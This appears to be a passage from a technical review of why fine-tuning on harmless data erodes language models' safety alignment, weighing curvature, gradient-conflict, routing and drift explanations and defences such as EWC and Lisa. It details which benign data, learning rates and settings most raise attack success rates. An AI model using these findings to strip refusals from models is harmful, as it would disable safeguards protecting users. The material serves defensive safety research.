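Such a valley is a special case, and nothing suggests that fine-tuning usually follows one, though it shows that the three conditions don't guarantee the damage. They describe how the path bends, but the damage also depends on how the safe region bends. Springer and colleagues address this in another appendix, where the sensitive directions can rotate during training. There, the law holds only if the coupling is stronger than a term for the rotation. That term grows with $t^2$, as fast as the drift, although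 the main text describes the corrections as changes to constants and lower-order terms.

### What the experiments measured

To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset. They compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection and built a Fisher matrix from the results. In every layer, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest.

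A matrix averaged from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero whatever the model was like. The steep decline among the remaining hundred is informative, because unrelated gradients of similar length would have produced nearly equal values. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found a decline when it repeated the measurement with 100 science questions as a control, so the pattern isn't unique to safety. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the total over the top 64 for safety, and 27% for science. By a standard rule of thumb, about 8 directions mattered for safety and 11 for science.

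The same paper found that extra safety training made the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers. This fits poorly with the idea that alignment creates a sharp and therefore brittle structure. However, as a model learned to predict refusals, the gradients on them would shrink anyway.

To test the link to actual harm, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

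| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 at random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 at random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
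| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama results with LoRA contradict this. Harmfulness fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after fine-tuning on either SamSum or GSM8K.

They then tried to predict these grades from the weights. For a weight change $\Delta W$, flattened into a list $w$ and compressed by the same random projection $R$ as the gradients, the Overlap Score is

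$$\text{OS} = (Rw)^{\top} F\,(Rw).$$

Apart from a factor of two, this is the Fisher estimate of the KL divergence that the update would cause on safe answers. A high score means the model moved a long way in directions to which safety is sensitive.

In the fully fine-tuned models, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was the selected Alpaca data, which made both models much more harmful but scored no higher than the harmless sets. This is the most important case because the theory is meant to explain how innocuous data can make a model harmful. Springer and colleagues call three of the datasets "seemingly benign", but only the selected Alpaca examples have innocuous content. The other two contain bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which are harmful in themselves.

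GSM8K may be a second exception. Full fine-tuning on it brought Qwen3-1.7B to 3.42, much closer to the result for the selected Alpaca data than to the result for SamSum. If GSM8K's overlap was as low as the paper reports for harmless data, the overlap score did not reflect that damage either.

Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection could explain the Alpaca result. This is plausible because two unrelated directions compressed to 4,096 numbers have a typical cosine of about 0.0125, so a smaller real overlap would be hard to see. Doubling an update's length without changing its direction quadruples its score, so some of the separation between datasets could reflect how far each one moved the weights. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would have tested this.

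With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harm in either model. Llama's LoRA results range from 1.10 to 4.89, the widest spread in the table, so they should have been the easiest to predict. Springer and colleagues think LoRA adds new dominant directions to a weight matrix, which makes the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide.

The score is presented as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the fine-tuning data and a stored Fisher matrix. But the formula needs $\Delta W$, which exists only after training. A developer could therefore use the score to identify risk before testing the model on harmful requests, but only after fine-tuning it.

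None of this measures the mechanism. A high Overlap Score shows that a model ended up in sensitive directions, but not whether it curved into them or headed there from the first step. Springer and colleagues tested each model only once after training, so their results can't show whether safety loss grows with the fourth power of time or some other power. They also didn't measure the coupling $\gamma$, because they considered the necessary curvature calculation to require too much computation.

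Testing the theory may take less computation than the paper suggests. The full matrix $H$ is too large to compute, but the theory needs only the product $Hg$, which a developer can estimate from two gradients, one at the aligned weights and one after a tiny step. In the two-weight example, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$ at the start and $(-1, 0.005)$ after a step of 0.01 along $x$. The difference divided by the step size is $(0, 0.5)$, which is $-Hg$. In a large model, rounding errors and the random choice of training examples would add noise to the estimate. The time law is even easier to test, because a developer only has to save the model after each step and plot the loss on a fixed set of refusals.

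Some indirect evidence suggests that first-order overlap doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, even the Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did substantial damage. One possible reason is that the training path curves.

### Whether first-order defences must fail

Springer and colleagues conclude that first-order methods can't detect or defend against this drift, and that current defences are "fundamentally insufficient". As an example, they describe the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* as a snapshot solution. They argue that curvature will inevitably bend the training path back into the sensitive directions unless a defence keeps updating its projection.

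The theorem doesn't establish this, because it describes training without any defence. Checking only the first update leaves a developer exposed to the curved path, but removing the sensitive part of every update protects against the drift the theorem describes. In the original two-weight example, blocking $y$ at every step keeps it at exactly zero, however strongly the task pulls on it, so there is no movement in that direction for curvature to accelerate.

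A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change, as they do in the curved valley. The figures are safety losses at time 0.4.

| Safe region | No defence | $y$ blocked at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight valley, $50y^2$ | 0.08 | 0 |
| Curved valley, $50(y+0.25x^2)^2$ | 0.000008 | 0.08 |

In the curved valley, the defence causes damage that free training avoids, because it holds the model to a direction that was safe at the start while the valley bends away. In their appendix, Springer and colleagues give an upper limit on how fast the sensitive directions can rotate, but they don't prove that the rotation is harmful, and they don't track it in their experiments. These directions probably do change in practice. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the largest safety eigenvalue in one part of the final layer grew elevenfold after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, though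 this is a change in sensitivity and not necessarily in direction.

Updating the projection during training deals with this problem. In the curved valley, recomputing the sensitive direction halfway through the run would cut the loss from 0.08 to about 0.02. Recomputing it after each of the first three quarters would cut the loss to about 0.005. This needs only gradients, so it is still a first-order method. Curvature is a change in the gradient from one point to the next, so measuring the gradient repeatedly detects it.

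*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the calculation is practical. It addresses the reverse problem, protecting a model's general abilities during safety training. Every few steps, the method uses small batches of data to estimate the directions important to those abilities, then removes those directions from the safety gradient. A similar method could protect refusals during ordinary fine-tuning if a few batches of refusals are enough to identify the directions that matter. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also proposes removing the parts of the gradient that conflict with safety during training.

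Even static defences sometimes work better than the theory predicts. *GradShield* (2026) filters training data by estimating whether an update on each example would lower a safety score. It computes this only once, at the original model and with a single safety prompt, and reports that the shortcut works well in practice. If the aligned model were exactly optimal, the slope of the safety score would be zero on average across prompts, and the filter would have little signal to use. Its success suggests that real models do have a useful first-order signal, although the slope for one prompt can be nonzero even when the average is zero.

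Blocking movement along the reversion direction gives a more mixed result. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, this cut harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. Blocking a single direction, fixed in advance, therefore prevented more than half of the harmful answers, but the rest arose without movement along that direction.

The best support for the idea that protection is temporary comes from longer runs. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA had an attack success rate of 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. This isn't a direct test of projection, because LoRA limits the updates without targeting safety. A slow drift in a straight line would also produce the same pattern. Either way, a defence tested on 100 examples may look much better than it is.

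Springer and colleagues call for methods that account for curvature. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) had already made curvature calculations feasible by limiting them to the small number of weights that LoRA trains and approximating the curvature step by step. However, it uses them to repair a model after fine-tuning rather than to steer it during training. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, make a narrower claim for the theory in a later abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They say that the theory's conditions are sufficient for damage and that static first-order protection "can fail" under them.

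## How the data and the training settings affect the drift

The curvature theory can't yet predict which harmless examples will damage a model, because nobody has measured the coupling it depends on. Other researchers look for the cause in the examples and in settings such as the learning rate.

### Harmless examples that pull against refusal

Some harmless examples may push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Researchers call this gradient conflict. One training step on an example $z$ changes the loss on another text $z'$ by approximately

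$$-\eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient. If $z'$ is a harmful answer and the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ makes that answer more likely.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this formula to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly. They took ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. An example scored highly if its gradient was similar to those of the harmful answers and unlike those of the safe ones. They also tried a one-sided score that ignored the safe answers. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

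| 100 examples chosen by | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest two-sided score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest two-sided score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Highest one-sided score | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest one-sided score | 53.1% | 47.9% |

The highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%. But the one-sided results count against the simplest form of the explanation, because the Dolly examples most similar to harmful data did almost no damage, while the least similar did a great deal. Even with the two-sided score, the lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than randomly chosen ones, although those results varied widely between runs.

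The high-scoring examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, so the format of the answers may matter more than their subject. He and colleagues also found that random mathematics examples were more harmful than random general instructions. Cao and colleagues later found the opposite in most newer models.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that the damage comes from outliers, meaning harmless examples far from what an aligned model normally produces. The researchers first looked for these outliers with an existing method, Self-Inf, but had to correct it because answer length biased its scores.

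### Damage from the least conflicting examples

In September 2026, *When Safety Routing Breaks* replied that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary to break safety. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety and, for comparison, on 100 random ones. They did this for the original model and two versions with extra safety training.

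| Starting model | Random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Least outlying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

More than half of the harmful requests succeeded in every case. Fine-tuning on random Dolly examples did similar damage, as did fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on either dataset. Still, the researchers overstate the similarity when they call the damage from the different subsets comparable, because choosing the examples least similar to harmful data cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 9 to 29 points.

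The test also has a problem because its similarity ranking, as the paper describes it, used only harmful answers as a reference. He and colleagues had already found this one-sided ranking unreliable. Their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave 53.1% on Llama-2, almost the same as the 52.7% in this test. The result is therefore evidence against the one-sided ranking but not against the two-sided one.

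### A fault near the output

*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers a different explanation, which it calls a failure of routing. A fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

Their main evidence is Fisher sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for one block of weights. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness for refusals rose elevenfold in the last layer's down-projection, the final matrix of its MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), but fell in the middle layers. For the science questions used as a control, sharpness in the last layer rose only by a factor of 1.2.

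The rise for refusals could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, because the gradients on refusals grow as a model becomes less likely to produce them. But that wouldn't explain why the sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is still informative.

The researchers then copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for starting with a refusal. But almost nothing happens after that layer except the conversion to word scores, so this would have restored nearly all of the preference wherever in the model the fault lay. A more informative finding is that the fine-tuned model's scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but its scores for compliant words rose earlier and further.

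Refusals were also easy to restore. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR of the model with 10,000 extra safety examples from 59.6% to 2.1%, without retraining. Fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought the ASR to zero. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model what is harmful, so the model had probably kept most of that knowledge.

Fine-tuning also damaged Llama's other abilities, which counts against the routing account. Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, so some of the damage was general. Qwen's results support the account better. After 100 examples, its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

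### When a harmful step also helps with the task

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, compared the direction that training takes with a harmful direction $h$. They defined $h$ as the change in weights that most quickly makes harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, the cosine between the two directions was above 0.3 in many layers and epochs, far more than chance would produce.

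The loss on harmful answers also fell during training, although the model never saw any. And the task loss was lower after a small step in the harmful direction than before it. This last result isn't independent evidence, because for a small step $\epsilon$,

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta + \epsilon h) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}\cdot h,$$

which is negative whenever training is already moving partly along $h$.

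If this overlap is typical, fine-tuning can reach the sensitive directions without following a curved path. But the direction may mostly represent answering instead of refusing, and some overlap is expected because Alpaca consists of answered requests. Repeating the measurement on mathematics data, which often does little harm, would show whether the overlap predicts damage.

In the paper's own results, a large overlap came with very little damage. Llama-2's harmful score rose from 30.9% to 33.1% on 1,000 test requests, a difference that could be due to chance. Vicuna's score rose by 8.2 points and Qwen2.5's by 4.4 points. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, Llama-2's score fell to 27.3%.

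### Scoring examples by their drift

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights throughout training. They built a danger direction by fine-tuning each model on harmful answers and a safety direction by training it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Then they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on Dolly and Alpaca and measured how far each had moved along the two directions.

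In all six runs, the models moved steadily along the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction. Qwen3-8B lost its safety in two phases when fine-tuned on Dolly. While its drift along the danger direction grew from 0 to about 6, its safety score, assigned by a separate model, fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The researchers connect this pattern with the flat floor and steep edge of a safety basin. Llama-3.1-8B didn't show the same pattern on Alpaca, where it lost its safety more evenly.

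The comparison between the two directions isn't quite fair because the danger direction came from supervised training on question-and-answer pairs, the same method as the harmless fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from a different method. Some of the drift along the danger direction may therefore just come from learning to imitate example answers. Measuring the drift along a direction built from harmless answers would show how much.

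In May 2026, the researchers turned the drift into a risk score for individual examples. The score is the part of the example's normalised update along the danger direction, minus the part along the safety direction, added up over the weight matrices. They sorted examples by score, formed five sets of 1,000, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. These are the ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca:

| Ranking method | Riskiest set | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest set |
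|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift score | 66% | 27% | 25% | 10% | 0.4% |
| He and colleagues' two-sided score | 33% | 27% | 18% | 38% | 27% |
| Safety rating of the text | 70% | 7% | 34% | 15% | 16% |

With the drift score, the ASR fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings. With the two-sided gradient score, it did so in only one of six, which is better evidence against gradient conflict than the test in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The drift rankings also worked across models. Sets separated using scores from Qwen3-8B gave the 32-billion-weight version ASRs of 28.9% and 2.0%, so much of the risk seems to come from the examples rather than one model's weights.

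Part of that risk is visible in the text of the examples. The last row of the table comes from a reward model that rated how safe each example looked. The sets it rated riskiest and safest differed by 43.8 points on average across all settings, compared with 49.9 for the drift score. "Harmless" datasets may therefore contain some examples that aren't entirely harmless.

The drift score also depends on where the researchers compute the gradients. They chose points in parameter space where safety was especially sensitive to movement. When they used less sensitive points, the Dolly set ranked riskiest for Qwen3-8B produced an ASR of 38.4% instead of 71.3%. This would make sense if the aligned model sits on the flat floor of the safety basin, where gradients give little information about the edge.

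### What the learning rate changes

The same data can do more or less damage depending on the learning rate. In *DataRx* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.2 with LoRA on seven narrow tasks, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. Before fine-tuning, the models' ASRs on the DirectHarm4 test were 12.75%, 9.5% and 65.5%, respectively.

The higher learning rate raised ASR substantially more in all three models and on most tasks. It also usually gave better task accuracy, so a developer who chooses the rate by accuracy alone may pick the more dangerous one. Mistral, the least safe model to begin with, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found fine-tuning on narrow tasks safe because they used low learning rates and well-aligned models.

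The table gives the ASR and task accuracy after training at the higher rate. These ASRs are averages over three safety tests, so they aren't comparable with the starting figures above.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.0%, 66.2% | 15.6%, 76.8% | 90.3%, 54.4% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 15.5%, 21.2% | 21.1%, 45.4% | 84.3%, 11.5% |
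| HellaSwag (completing sentences) | 21.4%, 93.5% | 20.5%, 92.7% | 75.6%, 93.1% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 16.5%, 84.6% | 21.1%, 85.1% | 77.1%, 83.0% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 14.9%, 62.4% | 17.5%, 64.2% | 74.6%, 56.7% |
| Magicoder (programming) | 28.5%, 56.7% | 20.7%, 77.4% | 81.9%, 43.3% |
| DocBlocks (translation, quality score) | 14.0%, 82.9 | 16.9%, 84.8 | 67.5%, 78.1 |

A higher learning rate moves the model's weights further from their starting point. In Chen and colleagues' Alpaca runs, roughly tripling the learning rate moved the weights more than twelve times as far. The training data also matters. At the same learning rate, Llama-3's ASR was more than twice as high after fine-tuning on school mathematics as after fine-tuning on translation, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues' datasets of equal size gave ASRs from 0.4% to 66% under identical settings.

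The optimiser also makes a difference, at least in short runs. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimisation. After 100 Alpaca examples, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. After 5,000 examples, it made little difference to either model's ASR.

### Unlearning refusal on harmless requests

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) examines how the training answers differ from what the model would already say. If an aligned model would refuse a harmless request, perhaps because the wording sounds dangerous, fine-tuning on a normal answer teaches it to comply instead. The researchers propose that this change can spread to harmful requests.

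They tested the idea by adding alarming keywords to ordinary requests and keeping the original answers. With four keywords added, Llama-3.1-8B behaved as follows:

| Position of the keywords | Refused before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 17% |
| At the end | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered through the request | 91% | 69% |

When the keywords were always in the same place, the model could learn to ignore that place, but when they were scattered it had no such shortcut and became less inclined to refuse in general. With a single scattered keyword, the model refused little to begin with, and the ASR was only 11%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning weakens refusal in general only if the change in behaviour is large and the model has no easy way around it. They ran each condition only once, but the difference between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss.

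They then built a dataset called SafeOff by rewriting whole requests so that the model was more likely to refuse them. For example, a question about computer viruses and worms became one about "malicious computer programs". Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 34.2% of the rewritten requests. After fine-tuning on them, its average harm score was 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. The ASR was 94%, but it was measured by keyword matching, and the harm score of 2.82 means that many of those answers were not fully harmful.

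In another test, the researchers kept the same 100 source examples and answers but varied how strongly the rewritten requests provoked refusal. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%, the harm score after fine-tuning rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

The researchers tried to isolate the cause but failed. If learning to comply makes a model unsafe, training on the same rewritten requests with refusals as the answers should leave safety intact. Both versions of this control reached an ASR of zero, but only because the models had started refusing requests in general. In a separate test of ordinary requests, one model refused all of them and the other refused 66.5%. The researchers call this control "attempted and unresolved". They didn't run the matching control, which would pair ordinary requests with refusals.

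The account also does not easily explain why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Aligned models rarely refuse Alpaca requests, so there is little refusal to unlearn. For a sample of the original requests, the typical probability of the standard refusal sentence was below one in ten billion. Yet Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model on general instruction data badly damaged its refusals.

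*DataRx* provides indirect support. Mixing 1% of randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, into the task data raised Llama-3-8B's average ASR from 20.2% to 59.2%. Some of those examples answered requests that the model would have refused, such as how to slip an insect into someone's food. The result shows that a small share of such examples can undo a refusal habit, but because these requests were harmful, it doesn't show that the lesson spreads from harmless ones.

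### A pull back towards pre-training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss of safety to the relative sizes of the pre-training and alignment datasets. The paper treats a model as a compressor of all the text it has learned. When the model is fine-tuned on new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. The paper calls this elasticity and compares it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

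The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last, without the older data. The theorem also covers only the amount of data, so it can't explain why 1,000 examples from one part of Alpaca do far more damage than 1,000 from another.

Ji and colleagues saved three models at successive points in a training run and trained each on another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later model on an earlier model's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. This could mean that models tend to revert, but it could also be because earlier models write more predictable answers.

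A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. But the second dataset directly opposed the first, so the experiment can't show that harmless data cause a model to revert.

The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest the opposite. After harmless fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, both Llama and Qwen had a lower ASR if they had been trained on 10,000 extra safety examples rather than 256. Yang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the weights don't literally return to those of the base model, because harmful fine-tuning moved them almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. A model could still return to its old behaviour through other changes to its weights.

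### Which explanations need a basin

Gradient conflict, drift along a danger direction and the effect of the learning rate all concern how the weights move, so they are compatible with a model leaving a basin, as is the overlap that Wu and colleagues measured. Most of this evidence would fit a steady slope just as well. Only the two-phase collapse points specifically to a flat region with an edge, because on a steady slope safety would fall in proportion to the drift. The routing account is compatible with a basin whose nearest edges lie in a few late-layer directions.

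Safety offset learning and elasticity can both be explained without a basin. The first concerns what a model generalises from its examples, and the second concerns how much of each kind of data it has seen. We could describe either one as leaving a basin, but that would explain something only if the distance or direction of the move predicted the damage.

The keyword experiment would be a good test of limits on how far the weights can move. Its appended and scattered versions used the same keywords and answers, but the attack success rate was 5% for the appended version and 69% for the scattered one. If both versions moved the weights equally far, such a limit couldn't block the scattered version without also blocking the appended one.

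## Holding the weights near their starting point

A developer can limit how far fine-tuning moves a model without knowing why the data would damage it. The usual way is to add a second term to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

$D$ measures how far the model is from a reference, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts relative to the task. $D$ can compare all the weights, only some directions in weight space (as in Yang and colleagues' AsFT), or the model's outputs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (2026) argues that most defences used during fine-tuning constrain only the weights and neglect the resulting changes in activations. The reference is usually the aligned model, but it can also change during training.

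Hard constraints and later corrections are alternatives to a penalty. A hard constraint stops the weights from moving beyond a fixed limit. A later correction lets the model train freely and then moves the weights back, as *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* does. Resta, a baseline in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), is also a correction. It adds a "safety vector", scaled by 0.3 in that paper, to the fine-tuned weights.

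Penalties and hard constraints differ most when the task loss pushes the weights strongly away from their starting point. For example, if a weight starts at 0, with a task loss of $\tfrac12 h(\theta-1)^2$ and a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, it settles at $h/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$, the weight settles at 0.2 when $h = 1$, but at 0.5 when $h = 4$. A hard limit of 0.2 would stop it at 0.2 in both cases. So a value of $\lambda$ tuned on one dataset may be too small for another.

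A quadratic penalty also has no slope at the starting point, so the first training step is identical to ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes this problem for its own constraint on outputs, and notes that the first few steps could break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. Its remedy is to raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

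### Two older penalties

The simplest anchor for weights is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested L2-SP on image-recognition networks. L2-SP pulls each weight towards its value before fine-tuning, rather than towards zero as the standard L2 penalty does. The paper found L2-SP much more effective and recommended it as the standard baseline for adapting a trained network. In LoRA the two penalties have nearly the same effect, because shrinking $A$ and $B$ also moves the model back towards its aligned version.

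Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) came slightly earlier, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). The problem was that a network trained on one task and then another abruptly loses the first. Borrowing an idea from neuroscience, that brains protect the connections behind old skills, the researchers gave each weight its own penalty:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2.$$

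$\theta^*$ is the set of weights after the first task, and $F_i$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$, so the weights that matter most to the old task are the hardest to move. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on altered images of handwritten digits, in a paper with the same title as the original. Networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those trained the plain way, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

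To protect safety, the developer has to compute $F_i$ from examples of safe behaviour. *Act on What You See* (2026) does this for a navigating robot, using camera frames classed as safe.

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which makes it practical to compute but discards information about how weights act in combination. In the earlier toy model of refusal, with weights $u$ and $v$, raising $u$ by 0.1 and lowering $v$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising $u$ by 0.1 and $v$ by 1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0072. With $\lambda = 1$, the EWC penalty is 0.0036 in both cases, which is unnecessary for the harmless change and too small for the harmful one.

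### What it costs to hold every direction

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. The task loss is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2 + \tfrac12(y-1)^2$, which is 1 at the start and 0 at the optimum, $(1, 1)$. The model stays safe as long as $y$ is at most 0.2. The table shows where training stops with a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda = 4$.

| What the penalty holds | Stopping point | Task loss | Safe? |
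|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 0 | No |
| Both weights | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.64 | Yes |
| $y$ alone | (1, 0.2) | 0.32 | Yes |
| $x$ alone | (0.2, 1) | 0.32 | No |
| A direction 10° away from $y$ | (1.11, 0.36) | 0.21 | No |

The uniform penalty keeps the model safe but gives up 64% of the possible improvement on the task. Holding only $y$ near its starting point keeps the model equally safe and gives up half as much, because $x$ is then free to reach its optimum.

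That advantage depends on knowing which direction is dangerous. If the developer holds $x$ by mistake, the task loss is again 0.32, so the developer couldn't detect the error from the task results. A smaller mistake can even look like an improvement. In the last row, the developer penalises $-0.17x + 0.98y$ instead of $y$. The model can then move along a line on which $y$ rises by about 0.18 for each unit of $x$, and it ends up unsafe with a lower task loss than the correct penalty gives.

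Raising $\lambda$ doesn't fix this, because even an infinitely strong penalty on the tilted direction would leave $y$ at 0.201, just outside the safe region. If the error were 30°, even that penalty would leave $y$ at 0.68. The uniform penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying the dangerous direction, and any $\lambda$ of 4 or more keeps this model safe.

In a real model, though, the uniform penalty may have to be very strong. One of Chen and colleagues' harmless Alpaca runs moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights 44 times as far as their harmful fine-tuning did, so a distance limit loose enough to allow the Alpaca run couldn't stop the harmful one.

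### How the older penalties did on language models

The evidence that plain L2-SP works as a safety anchor is weak. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instruction data with and without an L2 penalty. The penalty lowered the ASR from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and left it at 18.46% on Alpaca. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge model marks from 1 to 10, from 4.46 to 3.81 on Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.13 on Alpaca. The penalty was therefore strong enough to make the model less useful, but it barely improved safety.

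EWC's results are erratic, and it can hold the weights too loosely on one task and too tightly on another. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, aligned Llama-2-7B themselves and fine-tuned it with LoRA on three harmless tasks. On school mathematics, the ASR was 44.8% with EWC and 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. On programming, EWC cut the ASR from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model solved only 8.5% of the test problems instead of 20.7%.

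Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, got a worse result when they mixed 10% harmful examples into a film-review task. With EWC, the model correctly labelled only 11.6% of the reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model can't usually have been giving a valid label. Its harmful score was still 41.8%, compared with about 34% for a model that received only safety training. An anchor tight enough to stop a model learning two labels ought to have preserved its refusals too. Errors in identifying which weights matter for safety could produce this pattern, as could a fault in the set-up.

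### Lisa: alternating between safety and the task

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", is a defence for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, some of which may be harmful. It alternates between two kinds of training. With $f$ for the loss on safety examples and $h$ for the loss on the customer's data, each cycle has two stages:

1. Starting from the current weights $w_t$, train for 100 steps on $f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$, and call the result $\tilde w$.
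2. Starting from $\tilde w$, train for 900 steps on $h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w-\tilde w\|^2$. The result is $w_{t+1}$, where the next cycle begins.

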